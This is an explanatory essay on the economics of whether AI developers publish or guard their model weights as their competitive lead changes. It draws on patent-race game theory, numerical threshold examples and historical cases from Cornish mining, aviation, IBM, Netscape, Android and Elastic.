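Economists and lawyers studied strategic publication earlier, in races for patents. A patent office accepts only inventions that are new and not obvious given the prior art, which is roughly what the public already knows. A company can therefore spoil a rival's application by publishing before the rival files. In *Publish or Perish*, Parchomovsky (2000) suggested that a company trailing in a patent race has a reason to do this. Its rival gets a narrower patent or none, and the trailing company can keep using its own results.

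Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, modeled this idea as a game and found that few followers would want to publish. A follower that spoils the patent also spoils its own chance of winning it. It therefore weighs the profit it would make from the unpatented part of the technology against its expected loss, which is the patent value it would destroy multiplied by its chance of overtaking the leader. For example, if publishing would earn the follower $10 million and reduce the patent's value from $100 million to $60 million, it would publish only if its chance of overtaking the leader were below 25%.

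This looks like the claim about AI, since a company publishes when it has little hope of winning and keeps quiet when it has a real chance. But Lichtman and colleagues doubted that followers would use this tactic often. American law at the time favoured whoever had invented first, which protected leaders from it. When a follower could still use the tactic, the follower usually had a fair chance of winning the patent itself.

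More surprisingly, they found that a leader might publish. In their example, two companies must each spend 35 to stay in a race for a patent worth 100. The leader has a 60% chance of winning and the follower 40%, so they can expect to make 25 and 5. If the leader publishes some of its research, the patent will be narrower and worth only 70. The follower also learns something, and its chance rises to 45%. But 45% of 70 is 31.5, less than the 35 it must spend, so it gives up. The leader is then certain to win and makes 35, 10 more than it expected before.

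The leader gains only because the follower leaves. If the follower stayed anyway, the leader would have a 55% chance of a patent worth 70, and its expected profit would be only 3.5. An AI developer backed by a government or a rich parent company might well stay in a race that no longer looked profitable.

Followers also publish in the game in *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006), but they are still trying to win the patent, whereas the follower in Lichtman's game has almost given up on it. They publish when a rival is about to win, because publication sets both companies back and gives the follower time to catch up. A company is more likely to publish if it is patient and has a good chance of success.

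Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, also show why a company might publish while it still wants the patent. Publishing adds to what is publicly known, so an invention has to be better to qualify for a patent and the race lasts longer. In these models, publishing can benefit a leader, a follower that no longer expects to win, or a company that wants more time, so the models don't support a general rule that followers publish and leaders keep secrets.

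### Why patent results fit weights poorly

*Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Ponce, 2007) separates two effects of disclosure. Disclosure makes a rival less likely to get a patent, but it also makes the rival's research cheaper. A developer that publishes its weights helps its rivals' research but gets almost none of the legal benefit that disclosure can bring in a patent race. If DeepSeek publishes its weights, for example, OpenAI can still build a similar model, sell access to it and keep its own weights secret, because none of this requires a patent.

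The patent games may apply better to technical reports than to weights. A developer that publishes a new training method could prevent another company from patenting it. But it can do this without publishing the weights, so blocking a patent is no reason to publish them.

Lichtman and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't rely on patent law: publishing shows rivals how far ahead a company is, and some may give up when they find out. In a second example, the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the follower has 20%, but the follower thinks its own chance is 60%. The leader's publication corrects the mistake, the follower leaves, and the leader's expected profit rises from 45 to 50. But Lichtman and colleagues note that a private demonstration could send the same signal without making the research public. An AI developer can do this even more easily by selling access to a closed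 model and letting customers and testing firms see how good it is.

Customers impose something like the higher bar in Baker and Mezzetti's game. Few will pay much for a closed model that is worse than a free one, so each good open release raises the quality a paid model must reach. This mainly hurts developers whose closed models are about as good as the free one, whereas in Bar's game the company about to win suffers a real setback.

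Some game-theoretic models of secrecy are closer to AI development because they deal with intermediate discoveries. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies a technology that speeds up the development of a product, as mRNA technology did for COVID-19 vaccines. A new training method could do the same in AI. A company that discovers such a technology can patent it and charge its rival for a licence, or keep it secret. If it patents, the rival learns that it has the technology and can change its research plans in response, which can strengthen the rival's position when they negotiate the licence.

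Kim and Poggi find that companies conceal such discoveries when the prize for winning is very large and the law strongly protects a company that was already using a technology in secret before someone else patented it. If the prize is more moderate, companies disclose and license. The two companies start level, so the result concerns the size of the prize, not which company is ahead. Anton and Yao (2004) similarly find that companies protect large inventions mainly by secrecy where property rights are weak. If these results carry over to AI, developers might become more secretive about their methods because AI has become more valuable, whatever their rank.

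### How large a lead is worth keeping?

A simple calculation with invented numbers can put revenue back into the decision. Suppose a developer would gain 300 million dollars in value from diffusion, the spread of its technology to users and other developers, through sales of other products, recruitment and outside help. Each month of lead over its nearest rival is worth 100 million dollars, because some customers will pay for a better model than they can get elsewhere. Publishing the weights gives away the whole lead.

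Lerner and Tirole's comparison of what a developer gains by publishing with the profit it loses can be applied to the length of its lead. Suppose publishing would gain the developer 300 million but lose it 100 million for each month it is ahead. With a one-month lead it would lose 100 million, so it publishes. With a five-month lead it would lose 500 million, so it withholds. The gain and loss are equal at three months, and the developer withholds if its lead is any longer.

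The threshold model predicts that a developer with a substantial lead will guard its weights, but not that a developer will become more guarded as it catches up. A developer that was twelve months behind and is now one month behind still has no lead to lose, so the model predicts that it will keep publishing as it draws level and for the first three months after it moves ahead.

A formal model can predict an earlier switch to closed weights if it measures a developer's lead against the best open model instead of the best model of any kind. A developer might be two months behind a closed leader and five months ahead of every open model. If it keeps its weights closed, it can sell to customers who find the leader too expensive and the open models too weak. It then has an exclusive product to protect even though it still trails the leader. MiniMax's retreat from its restrictive licence fits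 this version.

The threshold also depends on how much of its lead a developer loses by publishing, which may be less than all of it because the developer keeps its training data and tacit knowledge. If it loses only half, publishing costs it 50 million for each month of lead, and the threshold rises to six months.

Companies in the same position can have very different thresholds for closing their models. For a seller of chips or cloud computing, diffusion might be worth 3 billion dollars instead of 300 million. It would publish until it was 30 months ahead, a lead it might never reach in AI. A start-up with nothing else to sell might gain only 50 million dollars from diffusion and close its models once it was more than two weeks ahead.

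A growing market can make a developer close its models, just as a growing lead can. If the value of a month of lead rises to 300 million dollars, the threshold for closing falls from three months to one. A developer that has stayed two months ahead would then close its models even though its lead had not grown. An observer who saw only that a leading company had stopped publishing could not tell whether its position or the value of the market had changed.

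The value of diffusion may also rise with the lead, because more people want a better model. If it rises by $50 million for each month of lead, the threshold is again six months. If it rises by $100 million or more, the developer never has a reason to withhold the weights. The usual claim therefore depends on exclusivity gaining value faster than diffusion as the model improves. This seems likely for a company that sells access to models, but less so for one that mainly sells chips.

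By the same calculation, a leader would resume publishing its weights as soon as its lead fell below three months, but the calculation does not include the paying customers the leader has gained by then.

### Better models without rivals

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) attributes a developer's decision to close its AI model to the model's quality. Its game has one developer of a general AI model and one specialist company that adapts the model to a particular field. They bargain over how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to be, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model. Openness makes these improvements cheaper, but the developer gives up some direct revenue in return for a better reputation.

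When the original model is weak, the developer often chooses partial openness, because it can't earn much from the model as it stands and benefits if the specialist improves it. A developer with a strong model can sell access without anyone else's help, so it tends to close the model completely. Qiu and colleagues think this may explain why Google publishes less capable models alongside its stronger closed ones.

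Their cost assumptions account for much of this result. They assume that releasing a model takes work, such as documentation and managing safety risks, and that each additional unit of initial quality adds one unit to the cost of a full release. Reputation brings in at most one unit for each unit of final quality, and only 0.1 or 0.15 in several of their examples. A full release therefore becomes less attractive as the model improves, even before counting lost sales. Releasing a stronger model may require more safety work, but it is hard to see why the cost should rise so steeply.

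The game also leaves out rival developers. It treats a model's strength as absolute, so a developer whose model improved by half would move towards closing it even if every competitor's model had doubled in quality. Real developers consider what is available elsewhere. OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed when it was new, but Moonshot published Kimi K3, a far more capable model, in 2026.

The evidence that Qiu and colleagues cite supports the same conclusion. Models that perform better have more closed components, and within each generation the best closed models beat the best open ones. But open models perform about as well as closed models from earlier periods. Developers thus tend to keep models at a given level of performance closed while that level is new, and to release such models openly once it is no longer exceptional. This pattern fits an explanation based on relative position better than one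 based on absolute quality. Qiu and colleagues leave competition between a closed incumbent and several other developers to future work, including when an established company would switch to open release.

### A rival for the same customer

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does include a rival. An established developer sells its AI model to a company, such as Cursor, that builds an application with it. In a second period, a newcomer offers an alternative AI model, and the company chooses between them. The two are equally capable, so the established developer is ahead only because it already has the company as a customer.

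In the first period, the established developer chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to be. Openness here includes documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. A more open model is cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more and pays more in fees. But some of the published material also makes it easier to adapt the newcomer's model later. The customer also gains experience with the first model that it can't transfer to another. The customer stays if this experience saves it at least as much as the published material would save it with the newcomer.

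In one of the paper's numerical examples, openness ranges from 0 to 1.5. If experience is worth little, the established developer chooses the full 1.5, charges the high fee and lets the customer leave afterwards, because keeping the customer would cost too much. Once experience is valuable enough to make the customer worth keeping, the developer cuts openness to about 0.3 but still charges the high fee. If experience is more valuable still, the developer charges the low fee and raises openness to more than 1.1. The customer then uses the model so much that its experience keeps it with the developer despite the published material.

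As the developer's hold on its customer strengthens, its openness first falls sharply and later rises. The claim under study predicts only the fall. The game also gives little support to the idea that a newcomer will be especially open. The newcomer chooses full openness, but so does the established developer in the second period, because the game ends there and neither has any later business to protect.

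Xu and colleagues also leave out competition from other hosts, an important cost of open weights. In their game, no other company can host the established developer's model, so the developer controls the price of access however open it is. It loses by being more open only if the customer later switches to the newcomer. If the game included hosts such as Together and Fireworks, a developer that published its weights could not expect to keep charging the high fee. Xu and colleagues give Alibaba, which has open Qwen models and its own cloud, as an example of the arrangement they model. The game fits a company like that better than one whose income depends on being the only seller of its model.

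## What should a leader do when its lead shrinks?

In the threshold model, a leader whose lead shrinks from five months to one should start publishing its weights, since it would still gain $300 million from diffusion but lose only $100 million in sales. Exclusivity is worth less when the lead is small, because customers can get almost the same model elsewhere.

But a small lead is also easier to lose. Suppose that whoever is ahead next year will win long-term contracts worth 2 billion dollars, and that the rival would be 20 percentage points more likely to overtake the leader after studying its weights. Publishing then costs the leader an expected 400 million (20% of 2 billion), plus the 100 million in current sales. That total of 500 million exceeds the 300 million that publishing is worth, so the leader stays closed.

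With a twelve-month lead, a release might raise the rival's chance by only 1 point, which would cost 20 million. As the lead falls from twelve months to one, the sales that exclusivity protects fall from 1.2 billion to 100 million, while the value of holding the rival back rises from 20 million to 400 million. The total value of withholding can fall and then rise as the lead shrinks. If publishing at a two-month lead raised the rival's chance by 4 points, withholding would be worth 280 million. The leader would then publish a model when it was two months ahead but guard the next one if its lead had shrunk to one month.

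In the race that Mladenovic and colleagues model, the size of a lead makes no difference by itself, so neither effect appears. A small lead is a reason for more secrecy only if first place brings a special reward and the weights would help the rival win it.

### How much do the weights help, and how much does first place pay?

With a one-month lead and a $2 billion prize, the leader should publish if the release would raise the rival's chance of winning it by less than 10 percentage points. If the release would raise that chance by 20 points, the leader should publish only if the prize is below $1 billion. The decision therefore depends on the size of the prize and the increase in the rival's chance, both of which a developer can only estimate.

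A close rival may not need the weights much. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a paper on AI misuse, starts from the premise that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable one. The same premise applies to competitors. A rival that is one month behind already has its own route to nearly the same abilities. The weights might save it a few weeks, or more if the leader's design contains an idea the rival has missed. A few weeks can change who is ahead when the gap is one month, but a 20-point rise is probably too high an estimate for a rival that could learn much of the same from the leader's API or another open model.

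*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates how sales of AI models respond to small differences in test performance. It uses weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies can switch models by changing one line of text. By its estimates, three equally good developers would each have about 27% of the market. If one of them moved ahead by roughly three and a half months of frontier progress, its share would rise to 46%, and if it fell behind by the same amount, its share would drop to 14%.

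Even a short lead is valuable, but it has not let any developer take the whole market. On OpenRouter, the developer with the largest weekly revenue changed eleven times in 116 weeks. Anthropic held first place in 106 of those weeks, and three developers each kept more than 5% of revenue throughout the last year of that period. These figures are better evidence that each month of lead is worth a lot than that one developer can gain a decisive advantage. However, OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, and the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts. A developer that won several years of such contracts could have a decisive advantage that these figures don't show.

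### When rivals are level

Close competition also gives firms a reason to work harder to get ahead. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues compared competition with patenting among 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They treated thin profit margins as a sign of strong competition and weighted patents by how often later patents cited them. Patenting rose with competition up to about the middle of the range, then fell. Because innovation may also affect competition, they tested the result using policy changes such as privatisations and the opening of the European single market, and found much the same pattern.

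The explanation assumes an industry of two firms that are either level or one step apart. When level firms compete fiercely, both earn little, so each has much to gain by getting ahead. A firm that is behind has less reason to catch up, because it would then face that same fierce competition. In a numerical example based on the model's formulas, moving from the weakest to the strongest competition raises a level firm's rate of innovation from 0.71 to 1 and lowers a follower's from 0.52 to 0.41. In the British data, industries whose firms had similar productivity patented more at any given level of competition.

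The model includes copying as the rate at which a follower catches up without doing research. In the same example, under the strongest competition, raising this rate from 0 to 0.5 lowers the level firm's rate of innovation from 1 to 0.62, because a lead is less worth the effort if others can soon copy it. Publishing weights makes copying easier, so this result gives nearly level developers a reason to guard whatever might put them ahead.

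The support for secrecy is indirect, though. Aghion and colleagues measured innovation but did not study whether firms hid it. A patent application publishes the invention, so a rise in patents could mean more disclosure. Firms in the model also can't choose how easy copying is. A follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology whenever the leader advances, so a lead can never exceed one step. The leader therefore has no reason to do research, which makes the model a poor guide to how a leader should defend a shrinking lead.

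### A paid leader and a free rival

A leader can also respond to a free rival by staying closed and charging less. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models this choice for Microsoft when Windows faced Linux. In the model, new users in each period either buy Windows or take Linux for free. Each system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because users report faults and other companies write programs for it. Linux gains more from each additional user than Windows does, but Windows starts ahead.

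Suppose new customers would pay between 0 and 100 dollars more for Windows than for Linux, with the amounts spread evenly across that range. At a price of 50 dollars, Microsoft sells to half of them and earns an average of 25 dollars per potential customer, the most it can earn immediately. At 20 dollars, it sells to 80% and earns 16 dollars. The lower price costs Microsoft 9 dollars per potential customer now, but it keeps another 30% of new customers from choosing Linux and so protects the quality advantage that Microsoft can charge for later.

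If Microsoft considers only immediate profit, Linux eventually replaces Windows. If it plans ahead, Windows can stay in front however much faster Linux improves through use, with two exceptions. Past sales may lose their effect so quickly that Microsoft could not keep its lead even by giving Windows away. Microsoft may also have to leave the market if enough users, such as government offices, are committed to Linux at any price and Linux improves fast enough through their use.

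Both exceptions could matter in AI. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, so users won with a low price today may be gone in a few months. Singapore and Malaysia have chosen Chinese open models for national programmes, which looks something like a commitment to the free rival. But an AI model gains less from having many users than an operating system does, and a developer of open weights doesn't automatically receive data from those users. The free rival therefore lacks part of the advantage that makes Linux a threat in the model.

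AI developers have also rarely competed by cutting the price of a model already on sale. On OpenRouter, list prices changed in only 3.5% of weekly observations, and prices of widely used models rose as often as they fell. The cost of a given level of ability still dropped by about 71% a year, because developers kept releasing models that offered more for the money. For an AI leader, the nearest equivalent to Microsoft's low price is to release a better or cheaper model sooner.

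Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat also found that piracy can strengthen a leader that charges for its product. Someone who copies Windows illegally instead of downloading Linux pays nothing but adds to the number of Windows users. Data from 45 countries in 2001 support this idea only weakly. Linux sold less well on servers, relative to Windows, in countries where piracy was more common, but the relation could be due to chance. A leader can seek the same benefit by giving something away to people who would otherwise use a free rival.

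### Publishing older or smaller models

A leader whose lead is shrinking can publish an older or smaller model while guarding its best one. OpenAI took this approach in August 2025, when it published its gpt-oss models but kept its flagship models closed.

A developer seems to give up little revenue by publishing the weights of an old model. A frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter falls by about 96% in its first year, mostly because customers move to newer models from rivals. By the time a developer announces a model's retirement, typically eleven months after release, the model has 2.5% of its peak share and has earned 88% of the revenue it will ever earn there.

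A model with a small market share can still earn a lot if the market is growing. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so models still on sale after a year earned nearly as much as they had soon after launch. Zhang and colleagues think this overstates how much old models earn elsewhere, since OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers' total revenue. If OpenRouter had grown only as fast as those developers, an old model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. The revenue a developer would lose by giving an old model away also depends on what customers use its models for. A frontier model's share halves in nine weeks in programming but doesn't decline in translation, so a free old model would compete with paid translation much more than with paid programming.

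As open models approach the frontier, a leader has to give away newer models to get the same attention, because its older ones may no longer attract anyone. Early in 2024, the best open model was about nine months behind the frontier. By May 2026, it was about four and a half months behind, if we convert the gap in test performance that Zhang and colleagues measured into time at the frontier's average pace. A leader that published a year-old frontier model that month would have been offering a model more than seven months behind the best free alternative. To attract users on quality, it would have had to publish a model less than about four and a half months old, and models of that age still earn money.

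A small model can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to beat the largest open models. It can be the best model that runs on a laptop or on a hospital's own computers, where the leader's closed service may not be an option. But a new small model may reveal more about current methods than an old large one, particularly if the developer trained it the same way as its best models.

The earlier example can show when the mixture is best. Suppose the leader is one month ahead and would gain 120 million dollars from diffusion by publishing an older model. It would lose 10 million in sales of that model and 30 million from customers who stop paying for its best one. The release would also raise the rival's chance of overtaking by 1 percentage point. The table compares each choice with keeping everything closed, in millions of dollars.

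| Choice | No prize for staying ahead | 2 billion dollar prize |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything closed | 0 | 0 |
| Publish only the older model | +80 | +60 |
| Publish the best model | +200 | −200 |

Publishing the older model while guarding the best one is the leader's best choice only when there is a prize to protect. Without a prize, the leader gains more by publishing its best model. If better open models were already available and the older model brought only 30 million in diffusion, the leader would do better to keep the older model closed, with or without a prize. In general, the mixed approach is best when the lesser model attracts users without displacing many sales or revealing much to rivals, and when the best model is worth more guarded than published.

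### After another developer takes the lead

A leader that falls to second place no longer has the best weights to protect, so the arguments for publishing as a follower apply to it again. But it still has paying customers to lose. Suppose it earns 1 billion dollars a year from access, and publishing would let other hosts take 40% of that but bring in 300 million from wider use of the model. It would lose more than it gained, so it would stay closed until its access revenue fell below 750 million. A follower with an equally good model but only 20 million in access revenue would lose just 8 million, so it could choose to publish while the former leader stayed closed.

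A developer may keep its revenue for some time after losing its technical lead. Zhang and colleagues found that when a new model put a developer ahead of the other main developers, its advantage shrank by about 60% over the next year. They found no measurable decline in the revenue share it had gained, although that estimate is imprecise. Customers who have built tools around a developer's models may move to its next version instead of leaving. Xu and colleagues show that a developer has more trouble keeping such customers when those customers can apply their experience to another model, so the former leader's advantage depends partly on how much of its customers' work is specific to its own models.

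A former leader is already well known, so publishing its weights would bring it less attention than an obscure start-up would get. It can also keep selling a closed model that is temporarily second best if customers expect it to recover. In an extension of their model, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat let buyers consider the future value of each system. Buyers will pay more for Windows now if they expect it to stay better, but may demand a lower price if they expect Linux to overtake it.

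A developer that loses its lead can reasonably expect to regain it in some cases. Zhang and colleagues simulated two developers that choose when to release new models, and the lead changed hands about two to twelve times a year, depending on the cost of a release. A developer that expects to be first again in a few months has little reason to publish its weights, because it cannot take them back. In a related simulation, however, a developer about three and a half months behind almost stopped investing in better models. If a former leader does the same, its customers will gradually leave and it will have less to lose by publishing.

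## How did firms in earlier industries behave as they took or lost the lead?

Firms in earlier industries also chose between sharing a technology and guarding it, and some changed course when their competitive position changed. The nineteenth-century cases don't fit the claim that position affects this choice very well, because competitors shared designs even when they led the world and mostly stopped once a new technology had replaced the old one. Firms in aviation and computing fit the claim better, although several started or stopped sharing at a different time than it predicts.

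### Rivals who published their results

Between about 1850 and 1875, ironmasters in the Cleveland district of north-east England kept building taller and hotter blast furnaces and telling their competitors how well each one worked. In 1983, the economic historian Robert Allen called this practice collective invention. Osterloh and Rota (2005) report his figures in *Open Source Software Development*. The average furnace height rose from 50 to 80 feet, and the temperature of the air blown into the furnaces rose from 600 to 1,400 degrees Fahrenheit, which saved much fuel. Firms published their results in engineering journals and, from 1869, presented them at meetings of the Iron and Steel Institute.

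Nobody yet understood furnaces well enough to predict how a new design would perform, so each one was an expensive experiment. A firm that heard about its neighbours' furnaces could learn from far more experiments than it could afford to run itself. Secrets were hard to keep anyway, because the engineers moved from firm to firm. Nuvolari notes in *Open source software development* that publishing also helped the engineers by building the reputation that got them their next job. Most furnace owners also owned local iron ore, a complement that became more valuable as smelting got cheaper across the district.

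Allen studied a whole district, so his case shows that competitors can gain by sharing, but not how a leader's interests differ from a follower's. Cornwall is a more useful case because its mines first dealt with a leader that guarded its technology. The mines needed steam engines to pump out water, and coal was expensive because it had to be shipped from Wales. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) compares engines by how many pounds of water they could lift one foot on a bushel of coal. The best older engines could lift about 10 million pounds, while James Watt's engine, which he patented in 1769, could lift 18 million and later 26 million.

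Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged each mine a third of what it saved on coal, and refused to license the patent to engineers with their own improvements. Some mines built unlicensed engines. Boulton and Watt won the resulting court case in 1799, but the patent expired the next year and Cornish mines never ordered from them again. By then, the partners were selling mainly to factories, so they could afford to lose the mines' business.

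In 1811, a group of Cornish mine managers started a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, that listed the design, operation and fuel efficiency of each engine. The engineer Richard Trevithick did not patent his high-pressure engine of 1812, and it became the standard design. Between 1821 and 1844, the average engine's efficiency rose from 28 million to more than 50 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal, and that of the best engines rose from 47 million to more than 100 million. The journal explains only part of the improvement, because high-pressure steam arrived at the same time and the expanding mines gave engineers many new engines to experiment with.

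Inventors who still tried to charge for their ideas did badly. When Arthur Woolf offered the mines his patented two-cylinder engine on terms like Boulton and Watt's, most waited for the patent to expire in 1818. He didn't patent the improved valve he invented in 1823.

Cornwall's mines shared their results both while Cornwall led the world in copper production and after it lost that lead. Bessen and Nuvolari report in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* that Cornwall produced about 70% of the world's copper in the 1810s and went on to lead the world in steam engineering. Its share of world copper fell to 10% in the 1860s and 3% in the 1870s, but the journal kept appearing until 1904.

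The mines could share reports on their engines because they sold metal, not engines. A neighbour's better pump took no customers away from a mine, and investors often held shares in several mines, so they profited from improvements at all of them. A mine could share and still make large profits. The Dolcoath mine, which reported on its engines more than any other mine in Bessen and Nuvolari's table, paid its investors about 20 pounds for every pound they put in. But another regular contributor, Cook's Kitchen, paid back only 16% of what its investors had spent, so the quality of the ore probably affected profits more than sharing did. An AI developer that publishes its weights, unlike the mines, gives competitors the product it sells.

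### When the old technology disappears

Bessen and Nuvolari's explanation of why sharing starts and stops has little to do with rank. In an invented example, rails made by an old method sell for 100 dollars a ton, and a few mills can make them by a new method for 70. These mills can't yet supply the whole market, so the price stays near 100. If one of them finds an improvement that cuts its cost to 60, it earns about 40 dollars a ton whether or not its neighbour has the improvement too. Sharing therefore doesn't reduce its profit, and the neighbour may share an improvement in return.

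Once the new mills can supply everyone, competition between them pushes the price down to 70 dollars a ton. A mill that keeps the improvement secret now earns 10 dollars a ton. If it shares the improvement, the price falls to 60 and it earns nothing. Firms therefore all gain an incentive to guard improvements at about the same time, when they stop competing with an old technology and start competing with one another.

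American inventors shared many early power loom designs, then patented more of their work around the time power looms finished replacing handlooms. The mechanic William Gilmour built a power loom in 1817, did not patent it, and let another mechanic have the drawings for 10 dollars. The Boston Manufacturing Company had patented its own loom two years earlier and at first sold licences. But a licence brought in 15 dollars once, while a loom in the company's own mill earned more than 200 dollars a year. In 1823, the company stopped selling licences except to closely related firms, though its later inventions spread through the industry without patents. By 1833, power looms had completely replaced handlooms and British imports of coarse cloth. The number of loom patents jumped at about that time, and inventors patented all the significant improvements of the 1840s and 1850s.

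American steelmakers shared technical knowledge with firms that held a licence. From 1866, any firm that bought a licence to the Bessemer process, a fast way of making steel, also received plans for a plant and training for two employees. It had to open its own works to the patent owners. The price of steel rail, after subtracting the cost of the iron in it, fell from 122 dollars a ton in 1867 to 27 dollars in 1877. In 1877, when steel from American mills had just reached 57% of the country's rail market, up from less than 1% ten years before, the existing mills formed a new patent pool and closed it to newcomers.

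The timing fits the theory only loosely, since iron rails still had much of the market in 1877. Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention* dates the open period in American steel from 1866 to 1885, which fits better because iron rails had almost disappeared by 1885. Closing the pool also achieved little, because several new firms entered the industry anyway.

Personal computers began with a similar period of sharing. Osterloh and Rota describe the Homebrew Computer Club, which formed at Stanford University in 1975. Steve Wozniak brought a computer he had built, the Apple, and passed around the plans so that others could copy it. Members then founded competing companies and had secrets to keep. They stopped coming to meetings, and the club disbanded in 1986. Wozniak and his friends were not behind any competitor when they shared their designs, because nobody was selling many personal computers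 yet.

### The Wright brothers

Before 1903, people who wanted to build flying machines wrote to and visited one another and published what they found. *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) finds that they treated the hundreds of aeronautical patents from before 1900 as publications and didn't use them to claim ownership. Orville and Wilbur Wright learned from this community. They exchanged many letters with Octave Chanute, an engineer who collected and shared other people's results, and drew on his glider design.

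The Wright brothers applied for a patent in March 1903, nine months before their first powered flight, and received it in 1906. By October 1905, they could stay in the air for more than half an hour. They then stopped flying until 1908 and refused to show the machine to potential buyers until they signed a contract. According to *The role of patents in the history of aviation*, an article from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, the brothers withdrew from the open community when they realised that their invention could work and make money. Octave Chanute criticised them for learning from others and then refusing to share.

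The Wright brothers are the best early example of competitive position affecting whether a firm shares its work. They shared their results while they were catching up with other experimenters and guarded them once they were ahead. They also owned no other asset, such as a mine, that would gain value from better aeroplanes built elsewhere, so they had to earn money from the aeroplane itself.

Secrecy gained the Wright brothers a few years at most. After their public flights of 1908, new manufacturers started up in several countries, largely using information that was already public, and European makers soon overtook the brothers. In the United States, the Wrights sued their rival Glenn Curtiss for patent infringement in 1909 and won on appeal in 1914. Historians still argue about how much the patent held back American aircraft makers. One disputed point is whether, in December 1916, the company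 that later owned the patent demanded 5% of every manufacturer's revenue, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. Some writers say the only evidence is two government letters. Patent Progress, a blog on patent policy, replies that these writers never looked for news reports from the time. In 1917, the government pressed the manufacturers to share their patents through a pool.

Other inventors changed their behaviour at the same time as the Wrights. *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (Meyer, 2025) covers about 14,000 patents from around the world. Applications in the main countries grew by 5% to 7% a year until 1905, then rose sharply until 1910. Meyer finds few licences or lawsuits before 1908. The count includes repeat applications for the same invention in different countries, and a patent discloses an invention as well as protecting it. Still, most of those who rushed to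 file had never led the field. The Wrights took the lead just as flying was becoming a business, so their case can't show which of the two changes made them more guarded.

### IBM and Netscape

When IBM introduced its first personal computer in August 1981, it led the world in large computers but was late to the market for small ones, where Apple, Commodore and Tandy were already established. IBM used an open design with parts from other companies, which helped it finish the machine in about a year. The design became the industry standard, but by the mid-1980s IBM was losing market share to Compaq and others, whose compatible machines often cost less.

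In April 1987, IBM introduced the PS/2 series. Most models connected add-in cards through Micro Channel, a patented system that did not accept the old cards and that competitors had to pay royalties to copy. In September 1988, nine competitors, led by Compaq, announced a rival system that still accepted the old cards. Many customers had no reason to give up the cards and programs they already owned. Competitors could keep improving the old design without IBM, and they copied the PS/2's graphics standard and its round keyboard and mouse sockets but little else. IBM sold its personal computer business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

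The claim that firms open their designs when behind and close them when ahead explains IBM's open PC design of 1981 quite well, but it also predicts that IBM would close the design as it took the lead. IBM instead kept the design open while its lead was largest and closed it only when the lead was shrinking. Closing a design at that point can make sense if rivals need the new version to catch up, but IBM's rivals didn't need it.

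Netscape published its browser's source code as it fell behind. In 1996, most people on the web used Netscape's browser, but by early 1998 the company had lost much of its lead to Microsoft's free browser. On 22 January 1998, Netscape stopped charging for its browser and announced that it would publish the source code, which it did on 31 March. A former leader has reason to keep its code private while customers are still paying for the product, and Netscape published only once it had given up on selling the browser.

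The release came too late to help the company. AOL agreed to buy Netscape that November. The programmers decided to rewrite much of the code, so the next major version did not appear until late 2000. By 2002, Microsoft had more than 90% of the browser market. The Firefox browser, which grew out of the published code, came out in 2004 and won back a substantial share, but it belonged to a non-profit foundation, so Netscape's owners gained almost nothing from it.

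### Unix, Android and Elasticsearch

AT&T's Bell Labs developed the operating system Unix from 1969 and distributed it with its source code to universities and companies, which helped improve it. In 1983, when Unix was widely used, AT&T released a commercial version without the source code, which Osterloh and Rota say cost $50,000 a licence. AT&T may have closed Unix because it had succeeded, but it may also have wanted to sell it for years before the law allowed it. Nuvolari notes that AT&T had until then been under legal restrictions as a telephone company. The change led the programmer Richard Stallman to start work on a free replacement in 1984, and a version of it built around Linux later displaced Unix on most servers.

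Google's Android fits the claim better. Google announced this phone operating system in November 2007, ten months after Apple presented the iPhone. Nokia, BlackBerry and Microsoft already had their own systems on the market. Google published the source code in October 2008, under a licence that let phone makers change and sell the software without paying. Google earned its money from advertising, so it gained whenever a new Android phone brought more people to its search engine.

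By early 2011, Android was the best-selling smartphone system. That year, Google withheld the source code of the tablet version, saying it wasn't ready for phones, and released it only in November, along with the next version's code. The app store and Google Maps had been closed from the start. After 2011, Google kept the core of Android open but put more and more new functions into closed software. In 2012, it added a closed package called Google Play Services, which many other companies' apps came to rely on for functions such as maps and notifications.

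A phone maker that wanted Google's app store also had to install Google's search and browser apps and agree not to sell phones with unapproved versions of Android. The European Commission fined Google 4.34 billion euros over such terms in 2018, and a court later cut the fine to about 4.1 billion. Huawei's experience suggests that Google's closed apps were valuable to phone makers. In 2019, American trade restrictions stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use Android's open core, but its phone sales outside China fell steeply. Further restrictions in 2020 caused a chip shortage at Huawei, which accounts for some of the fall.

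Google became more guarded with Android as it went from trailing to leading, as the claim predicts. It closed the parts that kept phone makers and users tied to its own services. But it kept publishing Android's core, because spreading it still brought in advertising revenue.

Elastic, by contrast, closed its software when its rank had not changed. Its product, Elasticsearch, helps companies search their own data and was already the most widely used program of its kind. Amazon had sold a hosted version since 2015, competing with Elastic's own service. In January 2021, Elastic announced that it would replace its open source licence with a choice of two others. One barred companies from selling the software as a hosted service, and the other allowed it only if they published the code for their entire service. Ordinary customers could carry on much as before. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is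 likewise aimed at large hosts.

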